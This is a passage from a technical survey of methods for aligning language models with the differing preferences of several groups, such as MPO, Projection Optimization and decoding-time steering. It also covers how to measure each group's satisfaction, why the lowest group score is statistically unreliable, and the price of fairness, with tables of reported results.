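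To give the groups' rewards a baseline, the method uses $\tilde r_g=\beta\log(\pi_g/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as each group's reward. Subtracting the KL penalty from its expected value gives

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\big[\tilde r_g\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_g).$$

The right-hand side is 0 when the policy equals the group's own model, and negative otherwise. MPO therefore minimises the largest distance between the shared policy and any group's own model. With this baseline the objective is min-max regret, where each group's value includes the KL penalty, though Wang and colleagues describe it as maximin.

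This matters when some groups have stronger preferences than others. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often and $\beta=1$. One group prefers the first response by 4 points and the other prefers the second by 1 point. MPO gives the first response 74% of the time, while an equally weighted product would give it 82% of the time. The group with the stronger preference still has more influence under MPO, but less than it would have under the equally weighted product.

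In the main test, Wang and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and trained one version to be helpful, one to be harmless and one to be humorous. The test therefore combined three qualities rather than the preferences of three groups of people. Wang and colleagues compared MPO with MaxMin-RLHF and with reward soups that gave each version equal weight. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the reference model's, and the win rates excluded ties.

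| KL coefficient and method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=0.1$, reward soups | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| $\beta=0.1$, MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| $\beta=0.1$, MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| $\beta=0.5$, reward soups | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| $\beta=0.5$, MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| $\beta=0.5$, MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |

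MPO had the highest minimum at both settings, but at $\beta=0.1$ its lead was under 2 points, all three methods were less helpful than the untrained model, and soups had the highest average. The result at $\beta=0.5$ is stronger, but Wang and colleagues give no error bars. MaxMin-RLHF also differs from the other methods in more than its objective, because it was trained by reinforcement learning with three public reward models, while the others started from models trained with direct preference optimization.

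At $\beta=0.1$, the humorous model's weight fell almost to zero, apparently because the harmless model was already humorous enough. At $\beta=0.5$, leaving any one of the three models out of the mixture lowered the average reward for the quality that model was trained for to below the reference model's. Wang and colleagues list two drawbacks of the method. The developer must keep several models in memory and must solve for the weights again whenever an objective is added.

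### Turning other objectives into a series of weighted sums

Projection Optimization handles the rest of the α family. The developer picks a value of α and a target $c$, which together define a set of acceptable lists of average rewards, those whose generalised mean is at least $c$. The method then looks for the policy whose average rewards are closest to this set:

1. Mix the single-objective models' output probabilities using the current weights.
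2. Estimate the average reward on each objective.
3. Find the nearest point in the acceptable set, and shift the weights towards the objectives that fall furthest short of it.
4. Repeat with the new weights.

Each round only has to maximize a weighted sum of the rewards, which output mixing does without training. For maximin, a policy is acceptable if every average reward reaches a target $c$. If the average rewards are (2, 1) and $c = 3$, they fall short by 1 and 2, so the new weights are one third on the first objective and two thirds on the second.

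The choice of target $c$ can change which policy is selected. For maximin, the method minimises the sum of squared shortfalls below $c$. Among the earlier policies P = (9, 1), Q = (6, 3) and R = (4, 3.5), with no mixing between them, a target of 3.5 selects R, as maximin does. A target of 9 selects Q, and a target of 20 selects P, the utilitarian choice. Xiong and Singh prove that the result is close to maximin when $c$ is close to the best attainable minimum, which a developer has to find by trial and error.

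Xiong and Singh trained one version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model for each of three public reward models, covering harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. They ran seven rounds and estimated the average rewards from 100 samples in each. With α = 0.5 and five weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness, their method always came closest to the target. Its distance ranged from 0.015 to 0.229, compared with 0.078 to 1.153 for rewarded soups and 0.079 to 1.137 for output mixing with fixed weights. On harmlessness and humour, their method and output mixing were within 0.006 of each other under three of the five weightings.

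Soups and fixed-weight mixing are designed to maximize a weighted sum, so poor results on a different objective are only weak evidence against them. Xiong and Singh also trained directly on the combined reward, and this baseline did worst in nine of the ten cases. They suggest this was because they had to replace negative rewards with zero, which leaves training with nothing to improve. The baseline also combined the rewards for each response separately (the ex post objective), whereas the test averaged each reward first and then combined the averages (the ex ante objective).

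Projection Optimization had a higher minimum reward than MaxMin-RLHF on harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135) but a lower one on harmlessness and humour (1.097 against 1.146). On the second pair, MaxMin-RLHF's rewards were also closer to the target of 1.5 that Xiong and Singh had set for Projection Optimization.

Xiong and Singh also extend the method to groups of people who value the same qualities but weigh them differently. A new group then needs only its own weights, not its own model, so this way of adding groups takes the fewest resources if the shared qualities capture what people care about. They propose asking a group's raters which quality is the main difference between two responses, then estimating the group's weights from the answers. Their experiment used weights fixed in advance and two imagined groups, one with α = 0.5 and the other with a maximin view. Projection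 Optimization came closer to satisfying both groups in seven of ten settings. In the other three, a policy trained on whichever was lowest among the two rewards and their combined score came closer.

### Steering one frozen model

A developer can combine the groups' rewards when the model answers, without changing its weights. The simplest way is to sample several answers, score each one with every group's reward model, and return the one with the highest welfare. Bakker and colleagues did this when they chose among 16 consensus statements. The method works with any welfare function of a single answer's rewards, so it can reach ex post objectives that output mixing can't. But sampling 16 candidates takes 16 times as much computation as generating one answer, and the result can be no better than the best candidate.

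Other methods steer the model during generation, favouring continuations with a higher expected reward. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the worst-case weighting of the rewards. The algorithm finds the least favourable weights by solving a convex problem, then samples from the best policy for those weights, which has an exact formula. In tests with up to ten objectives, Son, Bankes and colleagues report higher worst-case rewards and win rates than the baselines. They also distilled the method into a single model, which would remove the extra computation at generation time.

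*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, August 2026) shows how much a frozen policy limits this approach. The experiments used game-like simulations, not language models. Its method starts with agents trained to maximise total reward and learns a separate function that estimates how each action would affect a generalised Gini function of the rewards. At each step, the method multiplies the agent's action probabilities by a factor that increases with this estimate.

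The estimate depends on the reward each objective has already received, so the steered agent can make up for an earlier imbalance, as can the agents with memory described above. Siddique and colleagues say they maximise the welfare of expected rewards, but the signal their function learns from adds up to the expected welfare of each episode's rewards, which is the ex post objective.

In the simulation of sea otters and abalone described earlier, the steered agents kept the two populations more even than agents trained directly on the Gini function, and their total rewards were competitive. Steering did worse in a simulation of harvesting four crops. An agent trained with PPO got an average of 0.01 from its worst crop, and steering raised that only to 0.03, whereas an agent trained with PPO on the Gini function got 52.12. Steering raised the total reward from 700 to 804, while the Gini-trained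 agent's total was 483. However, agents trained on the Gini function with two other algorithms got only 0.00 and 0.05 from their worst crop.

This is probably because steering multiplies the probabilities of actions the agent already takes. If the agent hardly ever harvests a crop, even a large multiplier has little effect. Similarly, if a language model writes a group's language badly, reweighting its answers won't produce good ones.

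### Keeping a few models

Between a single shared policy and a separate policy for each user, a developer can train a handful of models and assign each user to one. This suits products for which every model needs separate approval. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of medical exoskeletons, for which US regulation requires software validation and clinical evaluation, so a separate policy for each patient would be hard to approve.

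Their method, published in July 2026, learns two, three or five reward functions by expectation-maximisation, much like the clustering loop in MaxMin-RLHF. Each user rates short recordings of a robot's movement as good or bad, and the method trains one policy per cluster. Every cluster also learns a little from all the other users, so that small clusters don't rely on a few people's ratings.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking or running robots with 30 scripted users, each of whom rated 50 or 100 recordings. They measured the average user's score, the geometric mean, and the average among the worst-off 30% of users. With accurate ratings, three or five policies beat the alternatives on all three measures for every robot. The alternatives included one policy trained on everyone's ratings and separate policies for each user, each of which had too little data to learn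 from. The pattern largely held when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the ratings.

The test simplified the problem by making each scripted user's preferences a weighted sum of the same three features, such as posture and steadiness of gait, so a few clusters could cover most users. Real users may differ in more ways. The test also assigned users to policies based on the ratings they had given in training, so it did not measure how well the method places a new user.

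Assigning a user to the wrong model can be worse than giving them a compromise. In the first section's example, suppose a developer offers one model that gives A and another that gives C. Users get 1 from the right model and 0 from the wrong one, so if the developer assigns 82% of them correctly, the average is 0.82, much better than the 0.5 everyone would get from the compromise, B. But if B were worth 0.8 to everyone, the two models would raise the average by only 0.02, and 18% of users would get 0. That error rate is plausible, since the earlier calculation gave about the same rate for raters with 19 answers whose types disagreed on four. If users chose their own model, the developer wouldn't have to guess, but users would have to try each model first. Offering B as a third model would give undecided users a safe default.

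The developer still needs a welfare function to decide which models to keep. Suppose three types of user make up 45%, 45% and 10% of the population. A model trained for one type is worth 1 to that type and 0.2 to the others, and a compromise between the first two types is worth 0.7 to both. If the developer can keep two models, a utilitarian developer would keep one for each of the larger types, for an average value of 0.92 and a minimum of 0.2. A developer using maximin would keep the compromise and the third type's model, for an average of 0.73 and a minimum of 0.7.

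Separate models also don't help when several groups have to use the same answer, as when a patient and a nurse both rely on a hospital assistant's summary of a treatment plan.

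## Measuring each group's satisfaction and the cost of protecting the worst-off

A developer with several candidate policies has to measure how satisfied each group is with each one, and how much average satisfaction is lost by choosing a fairer policy. The choice of measure, raters and baseline can change whether a policy looks fair and how large that loss appears, if there seems to be one at all.

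### Five measures of satisfaction

A per-group win rate is the share of prompts on which a group's raters prefer the trained model's answer to a baseline model's answer. Measuring it requires only comparisons, and the comparisons use text that the trained model writes. But the win rate measures how much a group gained, not how well off it is. Suppose that, on a common scale, training raises the value of the answers from 2 to 4 for one group and from 6 to 6.2 for another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group prefers the trained model's answer 88% of the time and the second 55% of the time. The second group has the lower win rate, although both models serve it better than they serve the first.

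Preference accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons that a model ranks in the same order as the raters. Ramesh and colleagues calculated it both from the preference scores their method learns and from the probabilities the policy gives to the two responses. The test takes little compute, but the model doesn't write the responses it ranks, so it can rank them well and still write bad answers. The highest possible accuracy also differs between groups. If 73% of a group's choices favour the same response on every pair, no model can score above 73%, but 80% would be a poor score for a group that agrees 98% of the time.

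Overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy for one group, especially when the test data have the same imbalance as the training data. Chakraborty and colleagues tested their pooled reward models on equal numbers of comparisons from both types of simulated rater. As the training mix went from 1:1 to 10:1, total accuracy fell from 68.6% to 56.8%, and accuracy for the minority fell from 70.4% to 42%. If the test data had also been split 10:1, the model trained on the 10:1 mix would have scored about 68.9%, and a developer would have seen almost no change in total accuracy.

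Distance to survey answers measures how far the model's predicted distribution of opinion is from a group's recorded one. The choice of distance depends on whether the answer options have an order. Suppose everyone in a group answers "strongly agree" on a four-point scale, and the model puts all its probability on "agree". The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move along the scale, so the model is off by one step out of three and scores 0.67. If the model had predicted "strongly disagree", it would score 0. Jensen–Shannon divergence ignores the order of the options, so it gives both predictions the worst possible score. Srewa and colleagues therefore used Wasserstein mainly for American questions, whose options usually have an order, and Jensen–Shannon for international ones.

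These scores can look high even for a model that has learned nothing about a group's opinions. If a group's answers split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four ordered options, a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.83 on the Wasserstein measure. The untrained models in the 2026 study averaged between 0.68 and 0.76 on the American questions, and the best of the trained models reached 0.87. Some of that gain may come from learning to spread probability more evenly. Reporting the score of a uniform answer next to the model's would help show how much.

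Asking people to rate the answers they receive comes closest to measuring satisfaction. Unlike a win rate, a rating describes a level of satisfaction. But groups may use the same scale differently, so a 7 from one group can mean the same as an 8 from another. The share of people who say an answer was good enough to use has a meaningful zero, but it doesn't measure how much better than adequate the answer was.

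Scores from the reward model used in training are the weakest evidence of a group's satisfaction. Srewa and colleagues state in their 2025 study that they report the training rewards as alignment scores. Training favors answers that the reward model rates highly, including those it overrates. Suppose 16 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest-scoring answer will look about 0.9 points better than average, entirely because of error. Reward models for small groups usually have the largest errors, so this overstatement is likely to be greatest for the groups that a maximin objective is meant to protect. A second reward model, fitted to raters whose data was not used in training, is a better check, although it may share some of the first one's mistakes.

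### Datasets with real people

Four public datasets supply most of the human evidence in this field.

| Dataset | What people did | Useful for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Answered multiple-choice questions in many countries | Differences in opinion between countries | Nobody judged a model's answer |
| OpinionQA | Answered multiple-choice questions in the United States | Differences by party, religion, income, education, race and region | Nobody judged a model's answer |
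| PRISM | Wrote their own prompts and rated the responses | Satisfaction with real conversations | Little data per person, and few people rated the same responses |
| Community Alignment | Compared responses designed to express different values | Disagreement within and between groups | The responses differ more than a model's usual answers do |

The survey datasets are the easiest to use, because they already contain a distribution of answers for each group. But a model that predicts what Nigerians think about the European Union may not give a Nigerian user a satisfying answer about it. Each country in GlobalOpinionQA also answered only some of the questions, so Srewa and colleagues scored their models against a small network's predictions of the answers. For questions a country did not answer, their test measures agreement with those predictions and not with real responses.

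Formatting can also affect the scores. In the same study, the untrained Llama model followed the required format for ranking the international options only 77% of the time, according to the study's format score. A low alignment score for such a model partly reflects answers the scoring program couldn't read, so learning the format can look like learning a country's opinions.

Community Alignment makes it easier to estimate the highest possible accuracy, because at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. On those prompts, a developer can check how often members of the same group agree with each other before attributing wrong predictions of their choices to the model. This is impossible with only one rater per comparison.

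### What simulated raters miss

Many studies replace people with a formula or with a language model that follows a short description. The resulting groups are unrealistically uniform because, for example, all the raters told to prefer concise answers have the same preference. The group's value is then also each member's value, and the disagreement within groups that matters so much in real data never appears.

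Simulated raters can also make a test circular. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 label the training comparisons and then judge the trained policies. A high win rate among "unfriendly" raters shows that the policy matches GPT-4's idea of what such people want. If that idea is wrong, the labels and the test contain the same mistake.

In their robot study, Kim and colleagues imitated human error by applying five kinds of mistake to the scripted users' labels, choosing among them at random and treating all users alike. This is more realistic than assuming perfect raters, but real people's errors may be concentrated in one group, for example if the instructions are in that group's second language. A maximin objective works poorly when errors are concentrated this way. Simulated raters also can't report a need that the researchers didn't think of.

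### Mean, minimum, gap and fairness index

Once each group has a value, most studies summarise the list in a few numbers. The gap is the best-off group's value minus the worst-off group's. Jain's index, which comes from network engineering, is

$$J=\frac{\big(\sum_g V_g\big)^2}{n\sum_g V_g^2}=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{CoV}^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of groups and CoV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the values divided by their mean. The index is 1 when all groups get the same, and $1/n$ when one group gets everything. The table adds a fourth policy, Z, to the earlier P, Q and R.

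| Policy | Group values | Mean | Lowest | Gap | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (9, 1) | 5.00 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 0.61 |
| Q | (6, 3) | 4.50 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.90 |
| R | (4, 3.5) | 3.75 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.996 |
| Z | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

Z has the smallest gap and the highest index, but both groups have low satisfaction under it. Even P is at least as good as Z for both groups. A developer could therefore improve both fairness measures by making the better-off group worse off, without helping anyone. The index also depends on where the scale's zero is set. Adding 10 to every value raises P's index from 0.61 to 0.93.

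This happens in real results. Both studies by Srewa and colleagues use the same formula to calculate a fairness index from the groups' rewards on each question, then average it over questions. In the 2025 study, they trained a model with a reward that was 1 if the model put all the options in a country's predicted order and 0 otherwise. The index for this measure was 1.00 whichever way they combined the countries' rewards, although the model got the order right less than 30% of the time. The 2026 version explicitly sets a question's index to 1 when every group receives the same reward, however low.

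The 2026 study by Srewa and colleagues also shows the index moving the wrong way. They fine-tuned each model on the most common answer to each question before reinforcement learning. The table shows how this affected scores on the international ranking task.

| Model | Fairness index | Average score | Lowest country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.827 to 0.831 | 0.461 to 0.339 | 0.434 to 0.329 |
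| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.846 to 0.824 | 0.363 to 0.461 | 0.351 to 0.450 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.832 to 0.817 | 0.326 to 0.360 | 0.277 to 0.351 |

For Gemma, the index rose while the average and the lowest score both fell by about a quarter. For the other two models, the index fell while both scores rose, so choosing by the index would have led to the wrong decision for all three models.

The index also depends on whether we compute it before or after averaging over prompts. The earlier model S, which gives two groups (8, 2) on political prompts and (2, 8) on coding prompts, has an index of 0.74 on each prompt but 1.00 on the groups' overall values. Both figures are correct, but the first measures fairness on individual prompts and the second measures fairness over all prompts together.

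A table of group values prevents most of these mistakes if it includes every group. Srewa and colleagues plot eight countries, each of which scores 0.88 to 0.89 under their method with the Gemma model. In their results for all countries, the average is 0.861 and the lowest score is 0.843. Unless the plot uses a different calculation, it leaves out the worst-served countries.

### Why the lowest value is unreliable

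With 50 prompts, the measured win rate of a group whose true win rate is 50% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/50}$, or about 7 points. The lowest of several measured win rates is noisy and also too low on average, because it tends to come from a group that had bad luck in the sample. The table gives the expected lowest win rate when every group has a true win rate of 50% and the errors are independent.

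| Number of groups | 50 prompts per group | 200 prompts per group | 1,000 prompts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.0% | 48.0% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 41.8% | 45.9% | 48.2% |
| 10 | 39.1% | 44.6% | 47.6% |
| 20 | 36.8% | 43.4% | 47.0% |

Because of sampling error, a study with 10 groups and 50 prompts would report about 39% satisfaction for the worst-off group even if the model served everyone equally. Dividing people more finely lowers the reported minimum through sampling error alone, in addition to any real differences that finer groups can uncover. If the groups judge the same prompts, their errors may be correlated, which makes this effect smaller.

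The group with the fewest judgements is the most likely to look worst off. Suppose nine groups have 1,000 judgements each, a tenth has 25, and all ten have a true win rate of 50%. The tenth group will have the lowest estimated win rate roughly 40% of the time, compared with 10% if all the groups had the same number of judgements. In those cases, a maximin objective based on these estimates would prioritise a group whose only disadvantage is a small sample.

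One remedy is to split the data. The developer uses half the judgements to find the worst-off group and the other half to estimate its value, so the chance errors that made the group look worst off don't affect the estimate. Sometimes the developer will pick the wrong group, and the estimate will then be for a group that is better off than the true worst. Another remedy is to average over several of the worst-off groups. Kim and colleagues report the mean of the worst-off 30% of their 30 users, or nine people, so one unlucky estimate matters less. With ten equal groups and 50 prompts each, the mean of the lowest three would be about 42.5%, which is still too low but closer to the truth than the 39.1% for the lowest group alone.

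Every group value should come with a confidence interval. For a win rate near 50%, a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points requires about 385 independent judgements per group. For the intervals of ten groups to all hold at once with 95% confidence, each group needs about 790. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two policies in one group's win rate, a developer needs about 1,570 judgements for each policy, or about 390 if the difference is 10 points. Judging both policies on the same prompts usually reduces the number needed for a comparison.

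Judgements from the same person tend to be correlated. If 50 people give 20 judgements each, and the correlation between two judgements by the same person is 0.1, the 1,000 judgements carry about as much information as 345 independent ones. It is usually better to recruit more people than to ask the same people for more answers, unless the purpose is to sort people into clusters. The confidence interval should come from resampling people, keeping each person's judgements together, rather than resampling single judgements.

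Two training runs on the same data can produce different policies, so the intervals should also account for variation across several runs. Ramesh and colleagues used five runs, and Kim and colleagues used three samples of users in their robot study.

### The price of fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, define the cost of a fair policy as the share of the highest attainable total that it gives up. With averages instead of totals, this is

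$$\text{price}=\frac{\bar V(\pi_{\text{util}})-\bar V(\pi_{\text{fair}})}{\bar V(\pi_{\text{util}})},$$

where $\bar V$ is the average group value and $\pi_{\text{util}}$ is the policy with the highest average. For P, Q and R, the highest average is P's 5. Nash welfare picks Q, with an average of 4.5, so it costs 10%. Maximin picks R, with an average of 3.75, and costs 25%.

The percentage loss depends on where the scale's zero is. Adding 10 to every value leaves maximin's choice and the 1.25-point loss unchanged, but the percentage loss falls from 25% to 8.3%. If the untrained model had an average value of 3, training could have added 2 points, and choosing by maximin would lose 1.25 of them, or 62.5% of the possible gain. A developer whose rewards have no natural zero should report the loss as a share of the gain over the reference model, or in points next to the worst-off group's gain.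 Moving from P to Q lowers the average by 0.5 points and gives the worst-off group 2 more, while moving from Q to R lowers the average by 0.75 and gives that group only 0.5 more.

Bertsimas and colleagues prove upper limits on the price for $n$ parties. The limits assume that the attainable lists of values form a convex set, which random policies ensure, that no value is negative, and that every party has the same best attainable value:

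$$\text{Nash: }\;1-\frac{2\sqrt n-1}{n},\qquad \text{maximin: }\;1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}.$$

| Number of groups | Nash costs at most | Maximin costs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 11% |
| 5 | 31% | 44% |
| 10 | 47% | 67% |
| 50 | 74% | 92% |

A simple example reaches the maximin limit for two groups. Suppose one policy gives the groups (1, 0.5) and another gives them (0, 1). The first has the highest average, 0.75. Maximin uses the first policy two thirds of the time, which gives each group 2/3 and lowers the average by 11%. Nash welfare always uses the first policy, so the average stays at 0.75.

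In the P, Q, R example, the 10% and 25% losses in average satisfaction exceed the theorem's limits for two groups. The theorem doesn't apply there because the first group can get as much as 9, while the second can get at most 3.5. If we divide each group's values by its best attainable value, Q has both the highest average and the highest Nash welfare, so maximizing Nash welfare doesn't lower the average. Maximin, with random policies allowed, lowers it by about 3%. The price of fairness therefore depends partly on how the developer compares groups, and a group that is hard to satisfy on the original scale raises it.

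The largest possible loss also grows with the number of groups. If the theorem's conditions hold, even maximin can't reduce total satisfaction very much with two or three groups, but with 50 it can remove nearly all of it. These are worst cases, and a typical set of groups would lose less.

### Reported results

The table lists results from studies that report both an average score and a score for the worst-off group. Each cell gives the fairer method first and its baseline second. Scores can be compared only within a row.

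| Study | Model | Source of judgements | Comparison | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Tulu 2, 7B | GPT-4 playing six types of rater | Maximin against pooling, types equally common | 56.9% against 54.0% | 55.9% against 52.8% |
| The same | The same | The same | Maximin against pooling, types 10:1 | 56.9% against 50.2% | 55.9% against 45.4% |
| Srewa and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 2, 2B | Predicted survey answers, ranking task | Minimum against average | 0.53 against 0.58 | 0.44 against 0.47 |
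| Srewa and colleagues, 2026 | Gemma 2, 2B | Predicted international answers, probability task | APPA against average | 0.861 against 0.839 | 0.843 against 0.812 |
| The same | Llama 3.2, 3B | Predicted international answers, ranking task | Minimum against average | 0.451 against 0.526 | 0.431 against 0.417 |
| The same | Llama 3.2, 3B | Predicted American answers, ranking task | Minimum against average | 0.434 against 0.475 | 0.294 against 0.270 |
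| Wang and colleagues, $\beta=0.1$ | Qwen 2.5, 7B | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three qualities | MPO against equal-weight soups | 51.2% against 53.5% | 46.3% against 44.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, $\beta=0.5$ | Qwen 2.5, 7B | The same | MPO against equal-weight soups | 55.0% against 51.9% | 53.1% against 50.0% |
| Kim, Zhang and colleagues | Film rankings, no language model | 1,297 people | Proportional policy against ordinary training | 59.9% against 77.8% | 49% of its proportional share against none |

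The figures for Chakraborty and colleagues average over their three pairs of rater types, and the worst-off figure averages the lower score in each pair. Wang and colleagues treat qualities of an answer as the groups. For Kim, Zhang and colleagues, the average is the win rate against a random film.

In four of the nine rows, the fairer method also has the higher average. No policy can have a higher average than the utilitarian optimum, so the baseline in those rows must have fallen short of that optimum or optimised something else.

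Skewed training data are one cause. Chakraborty and colleagues trained their maximin policies on balanced data, so only the first of their two rows is a fair comparison. In that row, maximin gains 3 points both on average and for the worst-off type, instead of 7 and 10.

Training on the average reward can also fail to raise the average. In the 2026 study by Srewa and colleagues, the untrained Qwen model averaged 0.730 on the international probability task. It scored 0.726 after reinforcement learning on the average reward and 0.810 after training on the minimum. Comparisons with this average-reward baseline show that some ways of combining rewards train better on a small model, but they don't show how much the average must fall to make a model fairer.

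A third cause is that the groups' preferences may hardly conflict, as in the film-review test and in the experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, where the prompt named the country. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that aligning a model across groups may be relatively easy on the international survey, and suggest tests with preferences that conflict more.

The two tasks in the 2026 study fit this explanation. Suppose two countries split 70/30 and 30/70 between two options. A predicted split of 50/50 scores 0.8 with each of them on the Wasserstein measure. A ranking has to put one option first, so it scores 1 with one country and 0 with the other. Compromise is therefore harder in the ranking task. There, training on the minimum gave the worst-served group a higher score than training on the average in all six combinations of model and dataset, but it also lowered the average in three of them,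 by 3%, 9% and 14%. The 14% drop, for Llama on the international data, came with only a 3% higher minimum.

The largest loss in the table comes from real people's film rankings, where favourites differ and the policy has to pick one film at a time. These percentages are not strictly prices of fairness, because nobody knows the highest attainable average for any language-model row.

### Tracing the trade-off

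A single comparison can't show whether a cheaper compromise exists. To find out, a developer can trace the whole curve of attainable averages and minimums:

1. Train one policy for each group alone. If a shared policy gives every group nearly as much as its own policy does, the groups hardly conflict and there is little to trade.
2. Choose one parameter that moves from the average towards the worst-off, such as α, the height of a floor, or the share $\chi$ of worst-case weight that Ramesh and colleagues propose for group losses. Train at five or more settings, including the plain average.
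3. Use the same reward models and data for every setting, and adjust $\beta$ so that all the policies end up about equally far from the reference model. Otherwise the settings differ in how hard they train as well as in how fair they are.
4. Repeat each setting with several random seeds, and measure every group's value with raters who took no part in training.
5. Plot the average against the lowest value, with intervals, and drop any policy that another one beats on both.

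The developer should also compare each policy with lotteries between the others. Using R 80% of the time and P otherwise gives the groups values of 5 and 3, an average of 4. Q gives the worst-off group the same 3 but has an average of 4.5, so it improves on the lottery. If Q's average were 3.9, a developer who cares only about group values would have no reason to train it. Mixing the output probabilities of finished models reduces the compute needed to trace the curve, at least for ex ante objectives.

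None of the studies in the table publishes such a curve. Srewa and colleagues plot the fairness index against the lowest score, but both can rise while the average falls.

The language models tested are also small by current standards. The largest in the table has 7 billion parameters, and the newest study, from April 2026, used three models with 3 billion or fewer. A larger model might serve several groups better at once where the small ones lacked knowledge or skill, which would reduce the measured loss from protecting the worst-off group. It could not remove the loss where two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt. Results from small models mix these two causes, so the percentages in the table are a poor guide to the loss in a current frontier model.
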